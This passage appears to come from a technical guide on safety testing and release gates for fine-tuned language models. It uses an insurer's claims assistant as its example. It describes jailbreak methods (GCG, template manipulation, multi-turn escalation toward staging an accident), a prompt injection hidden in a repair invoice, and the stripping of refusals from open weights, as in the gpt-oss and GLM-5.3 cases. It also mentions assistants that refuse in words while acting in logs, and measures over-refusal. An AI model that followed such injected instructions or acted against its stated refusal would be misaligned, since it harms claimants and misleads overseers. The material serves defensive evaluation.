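Chhabra and colleagues found that a public medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat fulfilled none of 100 plain AdvBench requests. It fulfilled 18.4% when the attacker manipulated how the model chose its words and left out the chat template. The rate was 31% under GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes the model comply. Customers of a hosted service usually can't change the template or run GCG on the model directly, but anyone can do both if the insurer publishes the weights. Publishing them therefore calls for further tests, including tests of malicious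 fine-tuning.

### Over-refusal

A model can refuse harmless requests too often and still comply with harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.03). The table gives their results for five of the models.

| Model | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, XSTest | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench |
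|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| Teuken-7B | 4.6% | 11.1% | 9.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 29.7% |

Airavata looks well calibrated on XSTest but unusable on OR-Bench. XSTest mostly uses harmless questions that contain alarming words, while OR-Bench covers subjects near the limit of what a model should discuss, such as a website for contentious opinions. A team that runs only one of these tests can miss a serious problem.

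Neither contains many insurance questions, so the insurer should add its own. It could collect real questions about suicide, arson, theft and fraud that its staff answered without hesitation, remove the personal details, and check that the candidate answers them too.

### Domain-specific harms

General tests showed little of the damage that fine-tuning did to Seth and colleagues' credit-risk assistant. After training on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate for generally harmful requests fell by only four points and its decisions improved, so a release gate based on those two results might well have approved it. Adversarial fair-lending prompts showed that it used traits such as sex and religion, and the team then tried to repair it.

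| Stage | Refusals, general harmful requests | Refusals, fair-lending prompts | Answers citing protected traits | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| After fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| After editing the weights | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| After editing and steering | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

To repair the model, the team first edited its weights and then added steering, which shifts the model's internal representations while it generates text. Strong steering in the late layers, where the diagnosis had located most of the problem, made the assistant much less useful. Weaker steering in the early layers gave the results in the last row.

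Fair-lending refusals recovered to their original level, but 83.3% of answers still cited protected traits, up from 66.7% before fine-tuning. The rise in refusals is only about two answers if the set had 24 prompts, as seems likely. The team also filtered the assistant's output but did not report what the filter contributed.

The starting model was a poor standard because it refused only 8.3% of the fair-lending prompts. A candidate that matched it exactly would show no safety drift but would still be unfit to assess loans. For domain harms, a team therefore has to define acceptable behaviour as well as compare the two models. Refusal may not be the right aim, because when an application mentions the applicant's religion, a good assistant can ignore it and assess income and debt. The share of answers that cite protected traits comes closer to measuring this than the refusal rate does.

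Public tests for specific fields are scarce. Chhabra and colleagues found few standard ones for law or finance, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 2,000 candidate prompts for each field and filtered them by hand, keeping 201 for law and 142 for finance. A team that copies this approach should expect to review many more prompts than it keeps. The insurer's own list would include requests to inflate a claim, forge a repair invoice, reject claimants by nationality or reveal another customer's file.

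### Multi-turn conversations

Cisco, which sells AI security tools, points out in *proprietary problems* (2026) that the common test suites HarmBench, AILuminate and TrustLLM are single-turn by design. Seth and colleagues did not test longer conversations either. Yet a user can spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking questions. For example, they might ask how investigators recognise a staged accident, then which signs are least reliable, and finally how to plan a crash that shows none of them.

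Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, from the data company Scale AI, records conversations in which people got past a model's defences. These people succeeded on more than 70% of the HarmBench requests they attempted, while automated single-turn attacks had succeeded on less than 10% against the same defences. Replaying the conversations is a weaker test than holding new ones, because the recorded messages respond to another model's output.

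To get around this, the insurer can have a second model play the user. It gives that model a goal and up to ten turns, and records the turn at which the candidate first gives harmful help. The judge should read the whole conversation, since each answer may look harmless on its own.

### Tool use

A claims assistant that can look up files or approve payments may act on a request even when its final message politely refuses, so the insurer has to score the actions in the log as well as the message. RedCode tests whether a model carries out risky operations in code. Han and Takahashi also used two parts of Meta's CyberSecEval, one with 500 requests to misuse a code interpreter and one with 251 prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a line in a repair invoice that tells it to approve the claim.

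These sets do not cover the insurer's own tools. The insurer needs a test copy of its claims system filled with invented customers, where it can run each task and check which records changed. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the consortium is developing a reliability standard for agents, which could eventually supply a common method.

### Privacy leakage

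No public benchmark contains the personal details in the insurer's training data, so the insurer has to build this test itself. One method is to invent 100 policyholders with random policy numbers, add 50 of them to the training data after the privacy filter has run, and keep the other 50 out. The insurer then gives the candidate each name and asks for the policy number. If the candidate produces six of the planted numbers and none of the others, it has memorised some of its training data.

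The planted records should be worded like real ones and appear as often, because repetition makes memorisation more likely. A clean result applies only to the questions the testers asked. The insurer should also try to extract details its filter is known to miss, and repeat the test in longer conversations.

### How judge models work and fail

A judge model receives the request and the answer and returns a label, but judges use different criteria. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, checks whether the answer falls into a listed hazard category. SORRY-Bench's judge, which its developers trained on 2,640 labelled examples, checks whether the answer helps to fulfil the request. Al Hasan and Biswas prompted general-purpose models to classify each answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

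Safe compliance is a useful category because a model can answer a harmful request without helping, for example by explaining why a plan is dangerous. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' Alpaca experiments, compliance rates from the SORRY-Bench judge were generally higher than harm rates from Llama Guard. For the smallest model, the two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions during training.

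Judge models agree much more about refusals than about harm. Al Hasan and Biswas compared a Llama judge with a Qwen judge across the 21 models. The two judges' over-refusal rates correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.99), but their harmful compliance rates did so only weakly (r = 0.36). On one benchmark, the Llama judge labeled 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers as harmful compliance, while the Qwen judge labeled 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly about answers with disclaimers or indirect help.

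A consistent judge error would matter less if it affected the starting model and the candidate equally, but fine-tuning can change how often the judge is wrong. Let h be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers it flags by mistake. Then:

```
measured rate = s·h + f·(1 − h)
```

Suppose 3% of a model's responses are harmful both before and after fine-tuning, and the safety evaluation flags 90% of harmful responses. If the model's new writing style raises the share of harmless responses wrongly flagged from 1% to 5%, the measured rate of harmful responses rises from 3.7% to 7.6%, although the model is no more harmful.

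In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) found signs of this error alongside a real loss of safety. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model, on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. Their judge, Qwen3Guard, flagged 5.2% of Korean answers to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 17.9% after. They detected no change in English. The Korean rate rose just as much when they left Korean out of the training data.

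Native Korean speakers then read answers from one run without knowing which model had written them. The judge had measured a rise of 14.1 points for that run. Three readers from outside the team found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, while one of the researchers, reading separately, detected no rise.

The share of Korean answers to harmless requests that the judge flagged had also risen by 5.5 points. Subtracting this from the average rise of 12.7 points leaves 7.2, which is within the range the outside readers found. This may subtract too much, since some answers to harmless requests could be harmful. Still, the check takes little extra work, because the insurer already has both models' answers to harmless prompts from the over-refusal test and only needs to run the judge on them.

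Judges do worse on answers produced by attacks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers that four open-weight models gave to direct requests and four automated attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Combining the judges did not help, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

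People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, and they found 1,437 of these (22%) harmful. The coin-flip result therefore applies to difficult answers. Accuracy should be higher in an ordinary test, where many answers are plain refusals.

The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely it is that a false alarm will be counted as a success. One method in the study, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any answer. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and independent errors, 1,000 harmless answers would have a 63% chance of producing at least one flag. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate of any attack, but it had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful.

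The insurer should therefore check the judge on answers from its own models. Reviewers should read a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote them. Reading only the flagged answers would reveal false alarms but not the harmful answers the judge missed.

### What human red-teamers add

Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave. Unlike a fixed prompt set, they can change their approach after each reply and follow up on anything odd. Specialists also know which answers would cause trouble in practice. An experienced claims handler can tell whether advice on staging an accident would fool an investigator, while most judges check only whether the model tried to help. Schwinn and colleagues' human labels didn't measure whether instructions would work either, since their rules counted them as harmful regardless.

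Claims staff, a security tester and speakers of each language the insurer serves could spend a few days testing the candidate, with a list of outcomes to aim for. The insurer should log every conversation, including failed attempts, and turn each success into several new test prompts.

People who label answers as safe or unsafe need clear rules, because their standards can differ more than the models do. In Nikkumbh and colleagues' tests of a second model family, one reader marked 83 of 150 answers from the original model as unsafe, while another marked 9 of 75 on prompts taken from the same 150. At least two people should label a shared sample, and the insurer should settle their disagreements before using the results. Red-teaming finds failures but can't measure how often they occur, because the testers choose where to look.

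### Keeping test prompts out of training

Searching the training data for overlaps with the test set, as Ai2 did for Tülu 3, catches copied prompts but misses paraphrases. A safer method is to split the prompts into training and test sets before anyone writes training examples from them. Translations and rewordings of a prompt belong in the same set as the original, because otherwise a model could learn to refuse a request in English and then be tested on the same request in Korean. Han and Takahashi kept about 40% of each benchmark for testing and used the rest to build their safety patch.

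Public prompts may already be in the starting model's training data, and people outside the developer can check this only if the model is fully open. The insurer therefore also needs a private set of prompts, much as MLCommons keeps half of AILuminate unpublished. Only the test system should be able to read the private set. Sending these prompts to a judge model hosted by another company would disclose them, so the insurer should run the judge on its own machines.

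Test results can also influence a model without any prompt entering the training data. If the insurer compares 20 checkpoints on the same prompts and picks the safest, part of that checkpoint's advantage will be luck. The insurer should use one set of prompts to choose among checkpoints and a second set to test the chosen candidate once. Engineers can add a private prompt that a candidate failed to the next training set, but someone then has to remove it from the private set and write a replacement.

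## Setting the threshold that blocks or allows a release

After testing, the insurer has results for the starting model, the version now in service and the candidate. A release gate turns these results into a decision. For each measure, the gate needs a limit, a reference to compare with, and a rule for handling the uncertainty of a finite test. The insurer should write these down before it sees the candidate's results, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons to accept a particular loss.

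### Limits on the level and on the change

An absolute limit caps a rate regardless of how earlier versions scored. A relative limit caps the change from a reference model. Part of the insurer's gate might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Measure | Absolute limit | Change from starting model | Change from version in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, general prompts | at most 8% | at most +4 points | at most +2 points |
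| Harmful compliance, insurance prompts | at most 3% | no limit | at most +1 point |
| Over-refusal | at most 10% | at most +4 points | at most +3 points |
| Claims accuracy | at least 85% | no limit | at most −2 points |
| Payments made without approval in the test system | none | no limit | no limit |

The insurance prompts have no limit relative to the starting model because that model can be a poor standard in a specialised field, as with Seth and colleagues' credit-risk assistant.

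Converting a margin into incidents makes it easier to judge. If the service receives 5,000 harmful requests a month and the test prompts resemble them, a rise of two percentage points in harmful compliance means about 100 more harmful answers a month.

A limit on the change from the version in service can't prevent small losses from adding up over several releases. Suppose the insurer had only this limit, and each release added 1.5 points of harmful compliance. The table shows what the other two limits would have done, ignoring measurement error.

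| Version | Harmful compliance | Change from version in service (limit +2) | Change from starting model (limit +4) | Absolute limit (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0% | | | |
| Release 1 | 4.5% | +1.5, passes | +1.5, passes | passes |
| Release 2 | 6.0% | +1.5, passes | +3.0, passes | passes |
| Release 3 | 7.5% | +1.5, passes | +4.5, fails | passes |
| Release 4 | 9.0% | +1.5, passes | +6.0, fails | fails |

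Drug regulators call this bio-creep, where each new drug is slightly worse than the last one approved and the losses add up. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), and set the margin for an acceptable drop in each at five points. Every proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version let both measures fall well below their original levels. Policies that compared it with every previously approved version prevented this.

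In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Comparing updates only with the original model performed about as badly as approving everything, because after the early gains an update could be much worse than the version in service and still beat the original. The insurer therefore also needs the limit relative to the version in service.

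The absolute limit matters most when the insurer changes its starting model. If the new model has a harmful compliance rate of 7%, a limit four points above that rate would allow 11%.

### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

Suppose the version in service fulfils 22 of 440 harmful requests and the candidate fulfils 35. The rates are 5.0% and 8.0%, and the difference is 3.0 points (2.95 before rounding). If each model had answered its own random sample of prompts, the standard error (SE) and 95% interval would be:

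```
SE = √( 0.050 × 0.950 / 440  +  0.080 × 0.920 / 440 ) = 1.66 points
interval = 2.95 ± 1.96 × 1.66 = −0.3 to 6.2 points
```

This interval includes zero, so the insurer might put the difference down to chance. But both models answered the same prompts, which allows a more precise comparison:

| | Candidate declines | Candidate fulfils |
|---|---|---|
| **Version in service declines** | 401 | 17 |
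| **Version in service fulfils** | 4 | 18 |

The candidate has 17 new failures and four fixes. The two models had the same result on the other 419 prompts, so the difference comes entirely from the 21 that changed:

```
difference = (17 − 4) / 440 = 2.95 points
SE = √( 17 + 4 − (17 − 4)²/440 ) / 440 = 1.03 points
interval = 2.95 ± 1.96 × 1.03 = 0.9 to 5.0 points
```

The paired interval excludes zero. McNemar's exact test gives the same conclusion. If the models were equally safe, each changed prompt would be as likely to be a fix as a new failure, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 4, in either direction, is:

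```
p = 2 × (1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330 + 5,985) / 2²¹ = 0.007
```

Pairing helps because related models tend to fail on the same prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) gave 75 pretrained models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, and tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 disguised harmful requests. After correction for sampling noise, the failure rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.984 between two models built from the same pretrained model, and at 0.811 when the pretrained models shared their data but came from different pretraining runs. Pairing should therefore help most when both versions come from the same pretrained model, and somewhat less after the insurer switches to another.

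The insurer should also have someone read the new failures. A candidate with 30 new failures and 30 fixes would show no net change, but it would fulfil 30 harmful requests that the old version declined. One of those answers could be more dangerous than all the fixed ones.

### Requiring evidence that a loss is small

The insurer's limit is a loss of two points relative to the version in service. The interval for this candidate's loss runs from 0.9 to 5.0 points, so the decision depends on how the gate applies the limit. The candidate passes if the gate blocks a release only when the whole interval is above two points, but fails if the gate allows a release only when the whole interval is at or below two points. The second, stricter rule is a non-inferiority test with a margin of two points.

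Under the lenient rule, a harmful update is more likely to pass if it is tested less, because a smaller test gives a wider interval and makes harm harder to prove. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which an update loses 20 points, the tolerance is five and the standard error is ten. The lenient rule releases that update 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

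They also simulated updates with up to 32 test categories and 512 examples in each. One category got worse by 0.022, slightly more than the tolerance of 0.020, while all the others improved. The table shows how often each rule allowed the update to be released.

| Rule | 1 category | 8 categories | 32 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless the test detects excessive harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
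| Release if the measured loss is within the tolerance | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Release only if the test shows non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The lenient rule did worse with more categories because it required stronger evidence for each alarm to limit false alarms. These losses were barely over the tolerance, so releasing the update would have done little extra damage. The 20-point example is more worrying because it shows that a small test can also miss a large loss.

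The stricter rule also blocks many good candidates. Suppose a candidate is exactly as safe as the version in service, and about 21 of every 440 prompts change result between them. With 440 prompts, the candidate would pass the two-point test only about half the time. The insurer would need about 940 prompts to give it an 80% chance of passing.

Zhang, Wu and Qian had the same problem with real models, which were small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Their non-inferiority gate rejected every proposed update, including those with higher average accuracy, because it had only 35 to 37 test examples per digit. A team in this position should collect more test data or justify a wider margin. Switching to the lenient rule would let updates through because the evidence was weak.

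A non-significant result in a test for harm does not show that two versions are equally safe. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) examined whether safety changes when a small model speeds up generation by drafting text for a larger one to check. In one part of the study, only two to four of 953 paired results changed for each pair of models, and McNemar's test showed no significant difference. With two changed results, the test's p-value can't fall below 0.5, so a significant result was impossible. The small number of changes is much better evidence that safety was stable. The study also tested for equivalence directly, with a margin of three points either way.

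### No failures, and too many tests

A perfect score still leaves some uncertainty. If a model's true failure rate is r, the probability that it passes 440 independent prompts without a failure is (1 − r)^440. This falls to 5% when r is 0.68%, so zero failures in 440 prompts show that the rate is probably below about 0.7%. At 5,000 harmful requests a month, a rate of 0.68% could mean 34 harmful answers. If the candidate reveals none of 50 planted policy numbers, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 5.8% for the leak rate. Both limits apply only to prompts like those in the test.

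An absolute limit needs the same allowance for uncertainty. The candidate in the worked example has a measured rate of 7.95%, just under the 8% limit, but its 95% interval runs from about 5.8% to 10.9%. The insurer can require the upper end of the interval to be below the limit, though it would then need a larger test or a higher limit.

Running several tests increases the chance of a false alarm. If a gate blocks a candidate that does significantly worse on any of seven independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it will block an unchanged candidate about 30% of the time (1 − 0.95⁷). Holm's method reduces this risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, or 0.0071, the next smallest with 0.05/6, and so on. The regression in the worked example has a p-value of 0.0072, so it would just miss the 0.0071 threshold.

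A non-inferiority gate that requires a pass on every test doesn't need a correction for multiple testing. An unsafe candidate gets through only if it passes the test on which its loss is too large, and that remains unlikely however many other tests there are. However, requiring a pass on every test also blocks more good candidates. If a good candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of seven independent tests, it has only a 48% chance of passing all seven. The insurer should therefore decide which measures can block a release and use the others for diagnosis.

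### Variation between answers and between training runs

Running the same model twice can change the result on individual prompts. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four open-weight models on 876 harmful prompts with five random seeds at each temperature. An external judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token, 5% to 12% of prompts received more than one label, and this rose to 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0. Errors by the judge caused some of these changes.

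In the worked example, 4.8% of the prompts changed result, so random variation could account for many of the changes. But random variation should produce about as many fixes as new failures, so it is unlikely to explain a split of 17 to 4. The insurer can measure this variation by running the version in service twice and comparing the two sets of results.

Averaging several answers per prompt reduces the noise. Larsen recommends one answer at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. For each prompt, the insurer then subtracts the old version's failure rate from the candidate's and uses the mean of these differences, d̄, and their standard deviation, s:

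```
interval = d̄ ± 1.96 × s / √440
```

The sample size is still 440, even with ten answers per prompt, because answers to the same prompt are not independent.

Retraining the model can change the result much more. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly with five seeds and tested each version on the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts. After four epochs, one version fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests and another fulfilled 82%, although the data and settings were the same. This nine-point gap is more than four times the insurer's two-point margin. Random variation in the answers contributed to the gap, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7.

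In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the order of the examples in safety training explained about 19% of the variance in how often models failed. The pretraining data explained 49% and the particular pretraining run 32%. These models and the Llama model each had a billion parameters, so larger models may vary by a different amount.

This variation matters when the insurer draws conclusions about the recipe, but it doesn't invalidate a gate's decision, because the gate approves one particular checkpoint. If one run with new data is three points safer than one run with the old data, the new data may have helped, or the difference may come from the random seed. Testing the two checkpoints on more prompts can't show which explanation is right. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language agents, notes that its own intervals cover variation between test cases but not between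 training runs. The insurer needs several runs of each recipe to compare them.

### Two gates tested on applications

Two 2026 studies describe release gates in use. Both tested applications built around hosted models, so the changes were to code and prompts, not weights.

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, followed a marketing assistant through 38 test runs over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases. The gate had five thresholds:

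| Measure | Required for release |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed | at least 80% |
| Context kept across a conversation | at least 90% |
| Response time for 95% of requests | under 15 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% |
| Answers with sources, where needed | at least 80% |

The gate promoted any build that met all five thresholds. It marked a build for rollback if any score fell below 70% of its target, and otherwise held the build for engineers to examine. It promoted 36 builds, held none and marked two for rollback. In both of those, only half the answers that needed sources had them.

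The study provides little evidence about whether such a gate catches safety regressions. Maiorano recalculated the decisions without the safety threshold, and none changed. The safety score was also identical in every run that used the same number of test questions, such as 97% with 59 questions and 96% with 106. The score therefore seems to have depended on the question set rather than the build.

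The rollback rule would also be too lenient for safety. Seventy percent of the 95% target is 66.5%, so a build that failed 30% of its safety tests would go to the engineers for review instead of being rejected outright.

In a check of 60 cases, two people agreed with the gate's verdicts 67% and 63% of the time, which for one of them was no better than chance. This is partly because 16 of the 20 cases the gate failed were too slow, which a person could not tell from reading the answer.

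The other study, *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026), deliberately introduced faults into a system that sorts support tickets and tested it on 60 tickets from each of two datasets. One altered prompt biased the sorting and another removed important safety rules. The gate blocked both prompts on both datasets.

| Dataset | Altered prompt | Change in policy compliance | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
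| Customer support | Biased sorting | −8 points | blocked |
| Customer support | Safety rules removed | −97 points | blocked |
| IT support | Biased sorting | −2 points | blocked |
| IT support | Safety rules removed | −93 points | blocked |

Almost any test would catch a drop of more than 90 points. The two-point drop is about one ticket in 60, which could easily be chance. The experiment did not include a harmless change to the prompt, so it can't show how often the gate would block a good release.

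An ordinary prompt revision had a larger effect than one of the deliberate faults. It made the system faster on both datasets, but average policy compliance fell from 97% to 89% on customer support tickets and from 96% to 88% on IT tickets. A team that measured only speed and sorting accuracy would have missed the drop in compliance.

The study also calculates an overall readiness score, a weighted average of quality, policy compliance, cost and speed. In the version that puts most weight on speed, policy compliance counts for only 15%, so a system that broke the policy every time could still score well if it did well on everything else. To prevent this, Maiorano made policy compliance a separate condition that no score could outweigh. The insurer's safety limits should work the same way.

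### What training frameworks provide

Teams that use reinforcement learning will usually have to build the safety part of a gate themselves. The RLOps survey by Zhang and colleagues shows which of its 14 frameworks cover each evaluation function:

| Function | Frameworks credited with it |
|---|---|
| Capability validation, which checks that measured gains are real | All except DeepSpeed-Chat |
| Risk auditing, for hidden harmful changes | None |
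| Version acceptance, which selects a checkpoint or decides whether to keep a change | TRL, trlX, NeMo-Aligner, NeMo RL and OpenRLHF |

The survey credits a framework for including a concrete mechanism, even through another tool or a supplied recipe, but doesn't rate how well the mechanism works. A framework that can select the checkpoint with the best score may still select an unsafe one if the score measures only task performance. The team has to add its own safety tests and make the selection depend on them.

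### Who may override the gate

Someone needs the authority to override a gate, because delaying a release can also cause harm. Suppose the version in service has started revealing customers' policy numbers and the insurer has no safe earlier version to restore. A candidate that stops the leak but narrowly misses the margin for harmful compliance may be the better choice.

The people who trained the candidate should not decide whether to release it after it misses a limit, since they have an interest in releasing it. The insurer could require approval from the manager responsible for the service and someone in its risk department. The lineage record should then state which limit the candidate missed, why the approvers accepted it and when the exception expires. Some limits, such as the ban on payments without approval, should allow no exceptions.

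An exception should not lower the standard for later releases. If the insurer compares the next candidate only with a version released despite failing the gate, the loss it accepted becomes part of the baseline. It should also compare the candidate with the last version that passed.

Commercial pressure is a reason to set the approval procedure in advance. Feng and colleagues note that manufacturers have sometimes changed medical products for financial gain without improving them. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that makers of medical software specify the changes they expect to make and the procedure for approving them. Once the agency accepted both, the company could release updates without a new review if they followed the procedure. The proposal did not specify the approval tests.

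### How repeated use wears out a test set

Each time the insurer tests another candidate on the same prompts, an unsafe one gets another chance to pass by luck. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. Each had at most a 5% chance of passing its test, but releasing any candidate that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. Choosing one candidate on separate data and testing it once also kept the error rate at its target. The simulation drew each candidate's scores independently, so the problem would be smaller for checkpoints from one training run, which tend to pass or fail together.

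Retraining after a failed test creates the same problem. If the insurer retrains with new seeds until a model passes on the same prompts, that model may be safer or may only have passed by chance. Zhang, Wu and Qian treat every repair after a failure as a new attempt that needs new test data, unless the team planned for repeated testing from the start.

One such plan is to divide a total error allowance among several attempts. If the insurer allows a 5% chance of a wrong approval across ten attempts, each can use 0.5%. Under the earlier assumptions, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing an equally safe candidate rises from about 940 to about 1,400. A fixed allowance eventually runs out, after which the gate can't approve anything. Feng and colleagues avoid this by limiting the total only within a moving window, which covered 15 rounds in their simulations. As old tests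 leave the window, the allowance they used becomes available again.

New prompts keep the test set useful, but they make scores harder to compare over time. The marketing assistant's question set grew from 59 to 133 during the study, and the assistant's task success rate gradually fell. Maiorano attributes this to harder questions, though the assistant may also have got worse. To distinguish between these causes, the insurer should run the starting model and the version in service on the new prompts whenever the set changes.

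If the insurer adds prompts because the version in service failed them, any candidate will tend to look better than that version, since some of those failures happened by chance. Chang and colleagues avoided this bias by using half of a model's answers to find its weakest prompts and the other half to measure how often it failed on them. The insurer can avoid it by having the version in service answer the new prompts again before comparing it with the candidate.

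## Extra tests and duties when the weights are published

Suppose the insurer publishes the weights of its claims assistant so that other companies can use them. The insurer could roll back a hosted service, but it cannot recall downloaded copies. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the guard model or the system prompt, and fine-tune it however they like. If the insurer later corrects a fault, only users who install the new version will benefit.

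Further training can remove a model's refusals cheaply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for people who couldn't remove them themselves.

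Tests of the released version therefore give only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. The developer also needs to know what the model could do after someone modifies it to cause harm, and how much that adds to what people can already do with models they can download. The insurer's starting model is already public, so someone looking for help with a toxin gains nothing from the claims assistant unless claims training taught it something relevant. The insurer should focus on what its own data might have added, such as knowledge of which staged accidents escape detection. It should also set a stricter limit on privacy leaks, because anyone with the weights can search them for customers' details as many times as they like.

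### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could do substantial further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

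Wallace and colleagues first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, while its general ability was maintained. They then used reinforcement learning to improve its skills in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to browse the web and work through specialist problems, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable software.

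They compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

| Test | Result for the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests, against o3 | One point better on one test, worse on the other three |
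| The same tests, against open models | Generally the strongest, often by a small margin |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | Similar to o3 on average, about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Slightly better than before, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | No successes without hints, for any model tested |

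Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. Neither helped much with cybersecurity, because the original model never refused those tests and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. Needing that many attempts would probably deter an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

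These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase openly available biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

The comparison probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss adds over other open models, since the team did not fine-tune those models for harm. But the test may have understated what gpt-oss could become, because a determined attacker might collect more training data or build better tools than the team did. Comparing each release only with existing open models also allows bio-creep, in which small increases in risk add up over successive releases, so Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well.

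### Releases in 2026

In July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time (Willison, *Inkling*, 2026). Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company trained variants of Inkling and a smaller sister model to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. The variants performed much like existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release and found no meaningful increase in real-world risk.

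Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. Its test seems less demanding than OpenAI's, because the company describes training the variants to comply but doesn't mention training them to get better at biology or hacking. It also gives no scores, so readers can't judge how close the comparisons were.

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws, up from 24.4 for the previous version, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals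 Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. A month later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, a competitor that keeps its weights closed. The comparison also favours hosted models, whose operators can add protections outside the weights. Still, the result suggests that GLM-5.3 lacked strong refusals even before anyone modified it, despite the two extra weeks.

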